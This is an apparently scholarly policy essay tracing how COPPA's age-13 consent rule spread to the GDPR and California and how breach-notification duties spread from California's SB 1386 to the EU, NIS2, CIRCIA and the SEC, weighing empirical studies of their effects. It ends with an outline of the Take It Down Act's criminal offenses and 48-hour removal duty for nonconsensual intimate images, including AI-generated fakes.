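Parents can later inspect the data and have it deleted. The company must keep the data reasonably secure, and it may not require a child to hand over more information than the activity needs. This rule limits what a company can demand even when a parent consents, but Ariel Fox Johnson writes that the FTC has rarely enforced it. In practice, a parent who wants the free app may have to accept the advertising that pays for it.

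Under COPPA's safe harbor, an industry group can ask the FTC to approve its compliance program, and companies that follow an approved program count as complying with the FTC's rule. Critics see this as the industry policing itself. The FTC and state attorneys general enforce the law, and families cannot sue under it. By September 2019, after about two decades, the FTC had brought 31 cases.

COPPA also has a preemption clause, which bars states from imposing liability that is "inconsistent" with the federal rules. In *Jones v. Google* (2022), a federal appeals court held that the clause does not block state-law claims over conduct that COPPA itself forbids. Tay Nguyen, who compared COPPA with the GDPR, goes further and reads the law as letting states set stricter requirements.

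### How 13 reached Europe

The EU's 1995 data protection directive did not mention children, but 13 had become the usual minimum age for social media across most of Europe before the EU legislated on it. John Carr, a British adviser on child safety, attributes this to American platforms, which had excluded under-13s because of COPPA and applied the same terms abroad. Exceptions included Spain, which adopted 14 in 2007, and the Netherlands, which already used 16.

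When the European Commission proposed the GDPR in 2012, its draft of Article 8 required a parent's consent for children under 13. The wording shows that this rule came from COPPA. COPPA defines verifiable parental consent as "any reasonable effort (taking into consideration available technology)" to inform a parent and obtain permission. The Commission's draft required companies to make "reasonable efforts to obtain verifiable consent, taking into consideration available technology". The shared phrase about technology is much stronger evidence of copying than the shared age limit. In its impact assessment, the Commission also named COPPA as the inspiration for the age limit.

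The European Parliament kept the limit at 13. It added a requirement for plain language and assigned guidance on consent to a board of data protection regulators instead of the Commission. In late 2015, a draft from the Council, which represents the member states' governments, raised the age to 16. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that nobody had publicly suggested this before and that outsiders couldn't tell who wanted it because the negotiations were closed. Child safety groups warned that the change would encourage teenagers to lie and could cut off those who needed confidential help. A Swedish company lawyer was not very worried, because Sweden's regulator already expected parental consent below about 15.

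The final compromise kept 16 only as a default, and the American number survived as the lowest age a country may choose.

*Consent for processing children's personal data in the EU: following in US footsteps?* (Macenaite and Kosta, 2017) compares COPPA with the GDPR to see what Europe could learn from COPPA's difficulties. It describes mandatory parental consent as new to Europe but familiar in the United States. Judging by the text alone, Europe followed the United States closely in requiring parental consent, but much less closely in how the requirement works. For instance, the FTC's rule lists acceptable ways of obtaining consent, while Article 8 of the GDPR leaves companies to work out what "reasonable efforts" means.

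Article 8 also applies only when a company relies on consent as its legal ground for using data. The GDPR allows other grounds, such as performing a contract. In 2015, the lawyer Eduardo Ustaran predicted that services for teenagers would turn to them. COPPA offers no comparable alternative, apart from limited exceptions. However, Article 8 may cover more services than COPPA. It applies to services "offered directly to a child", and Faisal (2025), in *Reforming Child Consent Under the GDPR*, reads the regulators' guidance as including general services where a company can reasonably foresee that many users will be children.

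National governments then had to pick an age, and some looked to the United States again. *The GDPR child's age of consent for data processing across the EU* (Milkaite and Lievens, 2019) traces their decisions country by country. The head of Estonia's data protection authority argued for 13 because Google and Facebook already used it, and Estonia adopted 13. The Czech government's first draft also chose 13, and its explanatory note cited COPPA, but the final law set 15. Google cited COPPA when it asked Croatia for 13, but Croatia chose 16. In Bulgaria, an e-commerce association argued for 13, but the country settled on 14, the age at which Bulgarians receive identity cards. The American example and the platforms' existing terms helped the case for 13, but governments with other priorities rejected it without great difficulty.

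### California lets teenagers decide

The California Consumer Privacy Act of 2018 gives all residents rights over their data, including the right to tell a company to stop selling it. For anyone under 16, the company must instead get permission before it sells the data. A parent gives that permission for a child under 13, while those aged 13 to 15 decide for themselves.

California thus kept COPPA's age limit but changed the rules for teenagers above it. Jeff Chester (2017), who helped lead the campaign for COPPA in the 1990s, had suggested something similar. He thought the GDPR's default age of 16 was well meant but mistaken, and wanted teenagers to get an honest explanation and then choose for themselves.

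The California act borrows from COPPA. It uses the term "actual knowledge", and the state's regulations list nearly the same ways of checking a parent's identity as the FTC's rule does. The act also closes a gap in COPPA by treating a company that willfully disregards a consumer's age as having actual knowledge of it.

| Part of the model | COPPA | GDPR, Article 8 | California's privacy act |
|---|---|---|---|
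| Whom it binds | Commercial online services | Online services that rely on consent | Larger businesses and data traders |
| Trigger | Directed to children under 13, or actual knowledge | Offered directly to a child below the national age | Actual knowledge or willful disregard that a consumer is under 16 |
| What to do | Notify parents and get verifiable consent | Get a parent's consent and make reasonable efforts to verify it | Get consent from the parent, or from the teenager at 13 to 15 |
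| By when | Before collecting data | Before using data | Before selling or sharing data |
| Who enforces | FTC and state attorneys general | National regulators; individuals can claim compensation | State attorney general and privacy agency |
| Penalty | Civil penalties of over $50,000 per violation | Fines of up to €10 million or 2 percent of worldwide turnover | Fines per violation, at a higher rate for minors' data |

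### Parents who help their children lie

Many general services banned under-13s in their terms of use because obtaining the parental consent COPPA requires costs money and puts families off, though the law itself doesn't forbid children from using any website. *Why Parents Help Their Children Lie to Facebook About Age* (boyd, Hargittai and colleagues, 2011) reports a July 2011 survey of 1,007 American parents of children aged 10 to 14 on how families responded to Facebook's ban.

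The parents reported that 19 percent of 10-year-olds, 32 percent of 11-year-olds and 55 percent of 12-year-olds had Facebook accounts. All of these children had to give a false birth date to join. Among parents who knew that their child had joined before 13, 68 percent had helped create the account. Of the parents who had helped an underage child, 90 percent knew that Facebook had a minimum age, so ignorance of the limit explains little of their involvement.

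Eighty-nine percent of parents thought Facebook should have an age limit, and on average they suggested nearly 15. Yet 78 percent could think of circumstances in which they would let their own child break such a rule, most often for school or to keep in touch with family. When the researchers asked why the limit existed, only two parents mentioned privacy. Many others took it for a judgment about maturity, like a film rating. The law was meant to give parents control over their children's data, but they understood it as a rule about who was old enough for Facebook and felt entitled to overrule it.

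The survey has limits. The parents belonged to an online panel that offered prize drawings, although the researchers weighted the answers to match the population. They also could not observe what would have happened without COPPA. Other figures that boyd and colleagues cite suggest that the ban did keep some children out. In a Pew survey of young people, 45 percent of 12-year-olds who were online used a social network, compared with 82 percent of 13-year-olds. A European survey found that use by under-13s was generally higher in countries where the leading network had no age limit.

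A false birth date continued to harm the children who used one to get in. A ten-year-old who registers as 13 will appear to be 18 at the age of 15 and will lose any protections the site gives to teenagers.

COPPA worked better on sites made for children. A study by the Center for Media Education, an advocacy group, found that these sites collected significantly less data a year after the law passed. Chester writes that techniques common in marketing to teenagers are rare on children's sites. Both had campaigned for the law, but their account fits the way the law is structured, because the operator of a site full of cartoons cannot plausibly deny that it is for children.

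### Why it pays not to know a user's age

COPPA applies to a general-audience service only when the service actually knows that a user is a child. If it asks for a birth date and a ten-year-old enters a false one, the company can collect her data as if she were an adult. If its staff then learn her real age, the company must get her parents' consent or delete what it has collected. Any serious effort to learn users' ages can therefore create expensive duties that the company would not otherwise have.

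In 2019, 26 state attorneys general told the FTC that a strict reading of "actual knowledge" "incentivizes companies to willfully ignore" signs of children on their platforms. The agency had said in its 2013 rule that it was not adopting a constructive knowledge test, which would cover what a company should have known. The choice of test belongs to Congress because the words "actual knowledge" are in the statute.

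Google and YouTube told toy brands in a presentation that YouTube was the leader in reaching children aged 6 to 11, while telling content providers that it had no users under 13, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC and New York Attorney General Reach $170 Million Settlement Against Google*. FTC officials said that even with this evidence, they would have had to prove in court that YouTube knew each channel was directed to children.

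The company settled in September 2019, paying $170 million and agreeing to build a system in which channel owners label their own videos as made for children. Collins notes in *FTC Reaches Landmark Settlement Regarding Kids' Privacy* that some of the settlement's terms exceed what COPPA requires. The labels make it much harder for YouTube to deny knowing which videos are for children, but channel owners are now tempted to deny it instead. Mondaq's *FTC Puts Content Creators on Notice in $10 Million COPPA Settlement* reports that Disney later paid to resolve allegations that it had failed to label its children's videos correctly.

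### Children's videos after the settlement

In January 2020, YouTube stopped showing personalized ads on videos made for children and cut back features such as subscriber notifications and personalized recommendations. Garrett Johnson, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *COPPAcalypse?*, measured how these restrictions affected children's content. They tracked 5,066 of the most popular American channels and compared changes in children's channels with changes in other channels over the same period. This difference-in-differences method removes trends that affected both groups equally.

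Relative to the other channels, children's channels produced 13 percent less content, and their makers moved toward videos for a general audience. The share of original content fell by 11 percent, manual captioning by 27 percent and user ratings by 10 percent. Views fell by 20 percent, and both viewing and production became more concentrated in the biggest children's channels.

The direction of these results is credible because creators had lost both revenue and a way of reaching viewers, but the size of the effects is less certain. The pandemic began closing schools about two months after the change and may have affected children's videos differently from others. Some creators and viewers also probably moved from children's channels to channels in the comparison group, which would make the gap between the groups larger than the actual loss. The figures combine the effects of fewer personalized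 advertisements and weaker recommendations, so they do not show the effect of a rule on data alone. They also do not measure the value of the privacy children gained or whether children were worse off with fewer videos.

### Revising the rule without Congress

The FTC has changed COPPA's rule far more than Congress has changed the statute. Congress let the agency write rules under COPPA through ordinary notice and public comment, a power it lacks for most privacy questions. The FTC began a major review in 2010, after smartphones and social networks had spread, and issued a new rule in 2013. That rule defined personal information to include photographs, videos, voice recordings, precise location and the persistent identifiers that advertisers use to follow a device.

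The agency also approved new ways to obtain parental consent. The original list included a signed fax, and the agency later added questions that a child would struggle to answer and software that compares a parent's face with an identity document. In 2017 the FTC confirmed that the rule covered internet-connected toys, but it allowed companies to convert a child's spoken command to text without consent if they deleted the recording almost immediately.

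The 2025 amendments require companies to get separate parental consent before disclosing a child's data to third parties, unless the disclosure is integral to the service. The FTC stated that disclosing data to train AI systems does not qualify for that exception. Companies must also have a written security program and may not keep children's data indefinitely. The amendments add biometric data, such as fingerprints and voiceprints, to the definition of personal information, and require the approved industry programs to publish their membership lists.

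This record weakens the case for lock-in. An agency can adapt a harm-specific law to technology that its drafters never imagined. But the FTC could not, on its own, raise the age limit or replace the knowledge test, the two features that produced most of the lying and deliberate ignorance.

### Britain's design code

The UK took a different approach with its Age Appropriate Design Code, which came into force in September 2020 with a year for companies to adapt. The code protects everyone under 18 and covers services that children are likely to use, whether or not the company intended them for children. Its 15 standards concern how companies build their products, and they put the child's best interests first. Privacy settings must default to the highest level unless there is a compelling reason otherwise, explanations must suit the child's age, and companies may not use design tricks to get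 children to give up data.

These duties apply even if a parent has clicked "agree". A company can no longer avoid them by choosing not to learn its users' ages, because the code requires it either to establish ages with a degree of certainty that suits the risks or to apply the standards to everybody.

Britain kept consent rules alongside the code. Its Data Protection Act 2018 sets 13 as the age at which children can consent for themselves. In 2023 the regulator fined TikTok £12.7 million, partly for using the data of children under 13 without parental permission. The conduct predated the code, so the case is little evidence of whether design duties work, but it does show that the regulator still enforces the older rule.

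California followed the British approach in 2022 with its own design code, whose findings refer companies to the British code for guidance. A federal judge blocked the law on free-speech grounds in 2023 and again in 2025. American legislators can copy a foreign model quickly, but in this case the First Amendment has been a greater obstacle than attachment to COPPA.

### Extending COPPA to everyone

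In an essay written while she worked for the advocacy group Common Sense Media, Ariel Fox Johnson proposed requiring companies to extend COPPA's protections to users of every age, with adults consenting for themselves. She would have preferred a comprehensive privacy law with stronger rules for children, but she doubted that Congress would pass one, whereas COPPA already had a text, regulations and a body of decided cases.

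Much of her argument concerns children. Companies spend time and money working out how to stay outside COPPA, because a 12-year-old has strong federal protection and a 13-year-old has almost none. If the same rules covered everybody, a company would gain nothing by ignoring its young users or encouraging them to lie about their age. A child who did lie would lose the parental check but keep the security, deletion and data-minimization rules. Makers of children's videos would no longer be at a disadvantage to other creators.

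Later evidence gives her mixed support on this last point. She questioned whether COPPA had suppressed children's content at all, but the YouTube study suggests that enforcing it did. Part of that decline, however, came from creators switching to videos for a general audience, and a rule for everyone would remove that reason to switch. The loss of advertising revenue would remain and would affect every channel.

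The greater difficulty is consent itself. Johnson concedes that the FTC has mostly enforced COPPA as a law about notice and consent. Adults seldom read privacy notices either, so extending COPPA to everyone might mainly produce more requests to click "agree", unless the FTC also began to enforce the law's limit on demanding unnecessary data. Companies would still have to check ages to know whether to ask the user or a parent.

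Boyd and colleagues view COPPA much less favorably but reach a related conclusion. They advise legislators to avoid age-based privacy rules altogether, because such rules encourage companies to exclude people and encourage users to lie.

### What lasted and what changed

The age limit of 13 and the requirement of parental consent for younger children have lasted longest. Thirteen is the limit in COPPA, the lowest limit the GDPR allows and the age at which young Californians start to make their own decisions about their personal data. Legislators have been much more willing to change the treatment of teenagers, the test of what a company knows about a user's age and the duties that apply after someone has consented.

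Path dependence explains part of this, because the platforms' existing terms made 13 the easiest age for European governments to accept. Lock-in is harder to show by the strict standard of Liebowitz and Margolis, which requires a better alternative that was known and feasible at the time. Congress knew of one alternative in 1998, the weaker parental rule for teenagers, because it was in the Senate bill. But the sponsors dropped it to get the rest of the bill passed, so it may never have been feasible, and the civil liberties groups who opposed it would dispute that it was better.

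Europe's differing age limits soon caused problems of their own. Future of Privacy Forum's *The European Commission Considers Amending the General Data Protection Regulation* describes how the Commission came to consider a single age for the whole EU. The debate has since moved from children's data to their access to social media. France, Denmark and Greece have pressed for mandatory age checks across the EU or a minimum age for social media, according to interface, a European policy institute. Australia has gone further, and since December 2025 its law has required major platforms to take reasonable steps to keep under-16s from holding accounts, even with a parent's consent.

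## Data breach notification and the spread of incident reporting

Breach notification, the duty to tell affected people or an authority that personal data has been exposed, spread from one American state to 45 within about seven years, whereas COPPA's age limit took 18 years to reach the GDPR. There is also unusually good evidence of copying. California wrote the first breach notification law in response to identity theft. Hospitals, phone companies, power grid operators and listed companies now have similar duties, but many of the newer laws require them to report to a government agency instead of the victim.

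### A hacked payroll server

On April 5, 2002, hackers broke into a server at the Teale Data Center that held payroll records and Social Security numbers for 265,000 California state employees. Staff noticed the breach on May 7 and told the employees on May 21. *California's Database Breach Notification Security Act* (Skinner, 2003) reports that the server sat outside the center's firewall and that a security patch installed on a second payroll server would have stopped the attack. A police task force had told the center to keep quiet during the investigation.

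The victims included all 120 members of the state legislature. One of them, Joseph Simitian, recounts the bill's history in *Security Breach Notification Six Years Later* (Berkeley Technology Law Journal, 2009). He already had an online privacy bill before the legislature, and less than 48 hours before the filing deadline he had added a duty to notify people of breaches. The lawyer who suggested the addition called it a long shot, and another adviser thought it might serve as a bargaining chip. The bill passed the Assembly with 41 votes, the minimum required.

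After the legislators received their own letters, Simitian and Senator Steve Peace moved the notification duty into two identical bills. The Assembly gave Simitian's bill final approval with no votes against. The law is usually known by the number of Peace's bill, SB 1386.

### What SB 1386 required

California's breach notification law applies to state agencies and to businesses with customers in the state. If one of them discovers a breach and reasonably believes that an unauthorized person has acquired unencrypted personal data, it must tell every affected Californian. The law covers a person's name when it is held together with a Social Security number, a driver's license or state identity card number, or a bank or card number and the code needed to use it.

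The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1386* (2002) requires a business to notify customers of a data breach "in the most expedient time possible and without unreasonable delay", but sets no deadline in days. The police can ask for a postponement. The business can write to each customer on paper or, under certain conditions, electronically. If that would cost more than $250,000 or involve more than 500,000 people, it can instead send emails, post a notice on its website and inform statewide media. Customers injured by a violation can sue. The act does not require the business to tell any public authority, and it prescribes no security measures.

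Business groups fought the bill. The Investment Company Institute, a mutual fund trade group, predicted in *California Senate Bill 1386, June 2002* (2002) that the bill would neither reduce nor prevent identity theft. According to Simitian, the concessions he and Peace made to industry included the encryption exemption, a narrower definition of personal information, and the cheaper forms of notice.

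In 2003, before other states had copied the law, Skinner argued that it was not yet a suitable model for national legislation. The act did not define encryption, so a company might claim the exemption for encrypted data even if its method was weak. It did not cover paper records, which are just as useful to an identity thief. It also did not require companies to look for breaches, so a company that kept no logs might never discover a theft and never have to report one. COPPA gives websites a similar incentive not to learn their users' ages. Skinner thought that ordinary contract and negligence claims would make it risky for companies to avoid discovering breaches, but the statute did not prohibit it.

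### ChoicePoint and the other 49 states

ChoicePoint, a company in Georgia, sold personal data for background and credit checks. In February 2005 it announced that identity thieves posing as legitimate businesses had obtained records on about 145,000 people. At first it notified only the 35,000 who lived in California, according to the Pew Charitable Trusts' *California Law on ID Theft Seen as Model* (2005). Officials in other states protested, and the company agreed to write to everyone. The ACLU's *The ChoicePoint ID Theft Case* notes that the figure of 145,000 also depended on the California law, because ChoicePoint had counted only the records that thieves accessed after the law took effect on July 1, 2003.

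Within days, a Georgia legislator had proposed a bill modeled on California's. *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) counts eight states whose laws took effect in 2005, 19 in 2006 and 17 over the next three years. The last two states, Alabama and South Dakota, adopted laws in 2018.

The wording of other states' laws shows that they drew on SB 1386, which defines a breach as "unauthorized acquisition of computerized data that compromises the security, confidentiality, or integrity" of personal information. Romanosky and colleagues report that state laws generally use this definition, including the word "computerized", which creates the gap for paper records that Skinner had criticized. They also found no tendency for states with more identity theft to act sooner, which fits imitation better than a response to local need. They cite the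 political scientist Jack Walker, who observed in 1969 that once enough states have adopted a program, legislators elsewhere find even weak demands for it hard to resist.

The state laws that followed California's varied. At least 25 states kept California's trigger, while others required notice only if the breach was likely to harm someone. Arizona capped its civil penalty at $10,000 and Florida at $500,000. Some states improved on the original by specifying what a notice had to contain, and by 2009 Simitian was citing nearly a dozen of them as a guide for California.

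California has amended its own law many times. Since 2012, organizations have had to send the attorney general a copy of the notice when a breach affects more than 500 residents. Simitian said this would let law enforcement "see the big picture" (Santa Clara County, 2023). The legislature extended the law to online account passwords in 2013 (California Board of Psychology, *SB 46 (Corbett)*, 2013) and to biometric data such as fingerprints in 2019. It also closed part of the gap for encrypted data by requiring notice if the thief may have taken the key as well. In January 2026, after 23 years, a general 30-day deadline for notifying residents replaced the requirement to do so "without unreasonable delay".

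Congress has never passed a general breach notification law, although *Federal Security Breach Notifications* (Regan, 2009) traces proposals back to 2005. ITIF's *How Congress Can Foster a Digital Single Market in America* argues that a single national standard should replace state laws, because companies with customers in every state must follow 50 versions. Others prefer a federal minimum that states can exceed, because states have produced most of the improvements.

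### From victims to authorities

In 2009 Congress applied the duty to health data through the HITECH Act, part of that year's economic stimulus law. Hospitals and insurers must notify patients and the federal health department. Companies outside the main health privacy law that keep personal health records must notify their users and the FTC. Both groups must also alert the media after large breaches. The act covers only "unsecured" data. This limit is a version of California's encryption exemption, but this time the government issued guidance on which encryption methods qualify.

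The EU introduced breach notification for telecoms companies in a directive the same year. A provider had to report every personal data breach to a national authority, and had to tell customers if the breach was likely to harm them. It did not have to tell customers if it could show that it had made the data unintelligible to outsiders. The directive does not mention California, and its wording differs too much from SB 1386 to suggest copying. But the American laws probably influenced the basic idea, since they were well known by then. A British parliamentary committee had recommended a breach notification law in 2007, calling it one of the most important steps the country could take for internet security.

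The connection between the telecoms rules and the GDPR is much clearer. A recital in the 2009 directive stated that users' interest in learning of breaches was not limited to telecoms and called for mandatory notification in every sector. The GDPR then copied the directive's definition of a personal data breach almost word for word, omitting only the reference to communications services. Articles 33 and 34 also kept the directive's separate thresholds for notifying authorities and notifying individuals.

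Later laws required organizations to report incidents whether or not personal data was involved. The EU's NIS2 directive of 2022 covers medium-sized and large organizations in sectors such as energy, transport, health and water. The US Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), also from 2022, covers similar sectors. In 2023 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) required listed companies to tell investors about serious cyberattacks.

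| Law | Who receives the report | Trigger | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1386 (2002) | Affected residents | Reasonable belief that someone acquired unencrypted personal data | "Without unreasonable delay" |
| US health data rules (2009) | Affected people, a federal agency and, for large breaches, the media | Breach of unsecured health data | 60 days; later for small breaches reported to the agency |
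| EU telecoms rules (2009) | National authority; customers if harm is likely | Personal data breach | 24 hours to the authority where feasible, under a 2013 regulation |
| GDPR, Article 33 (2016) | Data protection authority | Personal data breach, unless a risk to people is unlikely | 72 hours where feasible |
| GDPR, Article 34 (2016) | Affected people | High risk to them is likely | "Without undue delay" |
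| NIS2 (2022) | National cybersecurity authority or response team | Incident that severely disrupts a service or does considerable damage, or could do so | Warning in 24 hours, fuller notice in 72, final report a month later |
| CIRCIA (2022) | Federal cybersecurity agency | Substantial cyber incident, or a ransom payment | 72 hours for an incident, 24 for a ransom |
| SEC rule (2023) | Investors, through a public filing | The company decides that an incident is material | Four business days after that decision |

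Breach notices and incident reports serve different purposes. A customer who hears that a thief has her Social Security number can freeze her credit. A ransomware attack that shuts down a water plant may expose nobody to identity theft, but other plants may run the same software. An authority that learns of the attack quickly can alert those plants, even if the managers of the first plant don't yet know how the attackers got in. NIS2 therefore requires a short warning first and the details later, and recent laws on frontier AI require developers to report incidents for similar reasons.

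Reporting to the government instead of to customers also reduces publicity. Simitian wanted the California law to work partly through "shame and cost". Under CIRCIA, reports are exempt from public records requests, and regulators may not penalize a company using information they have only from its report. This may make companies franker, but customers can't punish a company for an attack they never hear about. The reporting duty also depends on a final rule from the cybersecurity agency, which published a draft in April 2024 but missed the statutory deadline of October 2025.

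The GDPR and CIRCIA both set a 72-hour reporting deadline, but this is poor evidence that Congress copied Europe. In 2013, three years before the EU adopted the GDPR, the Pentagon gave its contractors 72 hours to report cyber incidents.

### Whether notification reduces identity theft

Romanosky and colleagues compared identity theft before and after states adopted breach laws, using complaints that consumers made to the FTC from 2002 to 2009. They grouped the complaints by state and six-month period, which gave 800 observations. Because states adopted their laws at different times, the researchers could use difference-in-differences, as in the YouTube study, to compare states that had just adopted a law with states that had not. They also controlled for income, unemployment, population, other fraud, and related laws, such as those letting people freeze their credit.

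iTnews' *Do data breach notification laws lower the risk of ID theft?* reported that an early draft of a study by Romanosky and colleagues found no statistically significant effect. A later draft, with data up to 2009, estimated that the laws reduced identity theft by 5.7 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.7 to 9.8 percent. The version published in 2011 gives 6.1 percent. In the later draft, the reduction was about 4 percent and only marginally significant when measured in thefts per 100,000 people instead of the percentage change in reports. Stricter laws did not reduce identity theft more than weaker ones.

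The study relies on victims' own reports, and a breach law may make people more aware of identity theft and so more likely to report it, which would hide part of any benefit. The researchers tried to correct for this by counting newspaper articles on the subject. Companies that notify customers nationwide, as ChoicePoint eventually did, also help people in states without a law, which again makes the measured effect too small.

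On the other hand, the estimated effect may be too large. Romanosky and colleagues describe their result as a reduction in identity theft caused by breaches, but their data include identity theft of every kind, such as the use of stolen wallets. They report that company breaches caused at most 35 percent of thefts with a known source. If the laws affected only those thefts, a 6 percent fall in the total would require a fall of about 17 percent in thefts from breaches, which seems large given that many people ignore the notification letters.

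More recently, *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?* (Kesari, 2024) estimated the effects of individual provisions of these laws, using data from all 50 states over roughly two decades. It compared each state that adopted a provision with a weighted mix of other states with similar earlier trends. A basic duty to notify consumers, or a right for them to sue, reduced identity theft reports by about 3 to 5 percent. Requiring companies to notify a state regulator reduced reports by about 10 percent, as did extending the duty to some encrypted data.

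Identity theft reports rose by about 5 percent in states that required notice even of breaches unlikely to cause harm. Kesari considers such laws counterproductive. People who receive many pointless warnings may stop reading them, but some of the increase could also come from more people filing complaints after receiving a notice. States that require notice to regulators may also take identity theft more seriously in other ways, so the 10 percent figure may not reflect the effect of that requirement alone. It is still the best available evidence for requiring that breaches be reported to authorities.

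An earlier regression by Sullivan and Maniff, which Kesari cites, found that some provisions of breach notification laws reduced identity theft and others increased it. *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* (2024) calls the question of the laws' effectiveness "far from settled".

### The case that notification comes too late

In *Breached!* (2022), law professors Daniel Solove and Woodrow Hartzog argue that data security law focuses on the aftermath of a breach, when it can do little for the people whose data has already been exposed. They also think it focuses on the wrong companies. If criminals reach a hospital's records through a flaw in commercial software, the hospital has to notify its patients, but the company that sold the software may have no such duty, so a law can require millions of notifications without making any product safer.

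The way recipients respond to breach letters supports this view. ChoicePoint offered free credit monitoring to 163,000 people, and fewer than 10 percent accepted. In an FTC survey, 44 percent of identity theft victims had ignored breach letters. A survey by a Berkeley law clinic found that about 28 percent of recipients did not understand the possible consequences of the breach after reading the letter.

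The financial pressure on companies has often been modest too. ChoicePoint paid about $26 million in fines and fees, and its data remained valuable enough that the parent company of LexisNexis bought the business. The retailer TJX reported costs of $178 million from a breach involving more than 47 million customer records, yet a year later its quarterly profit was up 47 percent. Romanosky and colleagues cite research finding that share prices fell by an average of 0.6 percent on the day a company disclosed a privacy breach, then soon recovered.

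Defenders of the laws reply that disclosure gives companies some reason to spend on security even if most customers do nothing. A 2007 study by the Berkeley clinic found that companies made such investments after the laws took effect, but it could not establish how many breaches the investments prevented. Disclosure also produces information. Before 2003, nobody could count breaches with any confidence because companies had little reason to reveal them. Much of the research on breaches, including criticism of the laws, uses data that the laws created.

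Fred Cate, another law professor, argued that a letter is too little if breaches cause serious harm and an unnecessary expense if they don't. This is a strong argument against letters to individuals, who can do only a few things with the news. It is weaker against reports to regulators, who can investigate the company and look for the same weakness elsewhere. Solove and Hartzog's complaint about software makers applies to both letters and reports.

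### Whether notification displaced security duties

California went on to regulate data security itself after passing its breach notification law, SB 1386, although such a law might have left legislators feeling that they had already dealt with the problem. In 2004, two years after SB 1386, the state required businesses to maintain reasonable security procedures for personal information. The California Legislature's *AB 825* describes the two duties side by side. The state's 2018 privacy act built on both by letting consumers claim statutory damages, originally $100 to $750 per person per incident, when a breach of unencrypted data results from a business's failure to maintain reasonable security.

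Other states also combined breach notification with security requirements. Massachusetts passed its notification law in 2007 and in the same act directed a state agency to write security standards. Those standards, in force since 2010, require a written security program and the encryption of personal data on laptops. New York strengthened its notification law and added a security duty in a single act in 2019. By then about half the states had some general data security law for businesses. Nearly all the rest have only a notification law, at least in their general legislation.

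Many states may have passed up a better option, in the strict sense that Liebowitz and Margolis require. California's security duty took effect on January 1, 2005, before the notification laws that 27 states adopted in 2005 and 2006. Most of those states could have copied both of California's laws but copied only the notification law. Security duties might have been harder to pass, though, since they cost businesses money every year instead of only after a breach. The notification laws did not prevent states from adding security duties later, and several did.

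In Europe, by contrast, the duty to secure data came before breach notification. The EU's 1995 data protection directive required organizations to protect personal data with appropriate technical and organizational measures. Article 32 of the GDPR continues that duty and gives examples such as encryption and regular testing, so it does not come from breach notification. The GDPR does cover both in its section on security, Articles 32 to 34.

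Breach reports have helped regulators enforce the security duty. In 2018 British Airways told the UK regulator that attackers had stolen customers' data, and two years later the regulator fined the airline £20 million for poor security. Without such reports, a regulator would rarely know which of the many thousands of companies it oversees to examine. Solove and Hartzog could fairly object that the fine still came after the theft. NIS2 tries to address this by requiring organizations to manage cybersecurity risks even if they have had no incident, and national authorities can inspect the most important organizations before one occurs.

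### Pressure to report less

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to cut back the GDPR's reporting duty in a package of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus. Companies would have to notify the data protection authority only of breaches likely to create a high risk for people, the threshold that already applies to notifying the people themselves. They would have 96 hours to notify the authority instead of 72. They would also file through a single online portal, which would pass reports to the authorities responsible under the GDPR, NIS2 and several other laws.

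The portal addresses a real burden, because one ransomware attack on a bank can trigger reports to several authorities under different rules. The higher threshold is harder to assess. Kesari's results support not notifying consumers of low-risk breaches, but they also suggest that reports to regulators are among the most useful parts of these laws. Under the Commission's proposal, authorities would receive fewer reports of moderate-risk breaches, and those reports may reveal a common weakness before it causes serious harm. But an authority that lacks the staff to read its reports would lose little by receiving fewer of them.

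The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) wrote its 2009 health breach rule with online personal health records in mind. In 2021 a divided commission issued a policy statement applying the rule to fitness trackers, fertility apps and similar products, as Inside Privacy's *FTC Adopts Policy Statement on Privacy Breaches by Health Apps* describes. The statement also treated a company's own unauthorized sharing of health data as a breach, so a duty to notify people of data theft also came to limit what apps could quietly share with advertisers. The FTC has since withdrawn the statement.

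On September 9, 2026, the FTC rescinded its policy statement on health apps by a unanimous vote, with all of its members Republican appointees. According to CyberScoop's *FTC rescinds policy statement requiring health apps to notify customers*, the agency said that the statement had provided little benefit and that later rulemaking had superseded it. The practical effect is small because the FTC's *Health Breach Notification Rule* (2024) had already written the statement's broader coverage into binding regulation. The commission could drop its guidance with a half-page notice, but removing health apps from the rule would require another public rulemaking.

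## The Take It Down Act and AI-generated intimate images

The Take It Down Act, which Congress passed in April 2025 and President Trump signed that May, extends notice-and-takedown from copyright to intimate images published without the subject's consent, including AI-generated fakes. It takes much of its complaint procedure from the DMCA. A platform that ignores copyright complaints only loses a defense, but one that ignores a request under the new law faces penalties from the FTC.

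### The criminal offenses

Nearly every state already had a law on intimate images, and a 2022 federal law let victims sue anyone who disclosed such images. The Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) notes that it is unsettled whether the 2022 law covers fakes.

The U.S. Congress' *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish an intimate image of an identifiable person, whether the image is real or a "digital forgery" that a reasonable person could not tell from an authentic picture. If the subject is an adult, prosecutors must prove that the publication caused harm or that the publisher intended it to, that the subject had not voluntarily exposed what the picture shows in a public or commercial setting, and that it is not a matter of public concern. For a forgery, they must also prove that the adult did not consent to its publication. If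 the subject is under 18, it is enough to prove that the publisher meant to humiliate or harass the child or to arouse someone.

The maximum prison term is two years for images of adults and three for images of minors. Threatening to publish is also a crime, with slightly shorter terms when the threat involves a forgery. The act does not criminalize making a forgery and keeping it private.

### The removal duty

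The criminal provisions took effect at once, but platforms had until May 19, 2026, to set up a removal procedure. Suppose a student finds a fake nude picture of herself on a social network. She, or someone she authorizes, sends the company a written request with four elements:

- a signature, on paper or electronic
- enough information for the company to find the picture
- a brief statement that she believes in good faith that the picture is nonconsensual, with any relevant information that helps the company confirm this
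- contact details

The company must remove the picture as soon as possible, and within 48 hours at the latest. In the same period it must make reasonable efforts to find and remove any "known identical copies". It must also explain the procedure on its site in plain language.

The duty applies to websites and apps that serve the public and mainly host what users post, as well as sites that regularly publish nonconsensual intimate images. The act exempts email, broadband providers, and sites such as online newspapers, where the publisher selects the content and comments are incidental. It does not exempt private messaging. The FTC enforces the duty, even against nonprofits, which are normally outside its jurisdiction. The student cannot sue the platform under the act if it ignores her.

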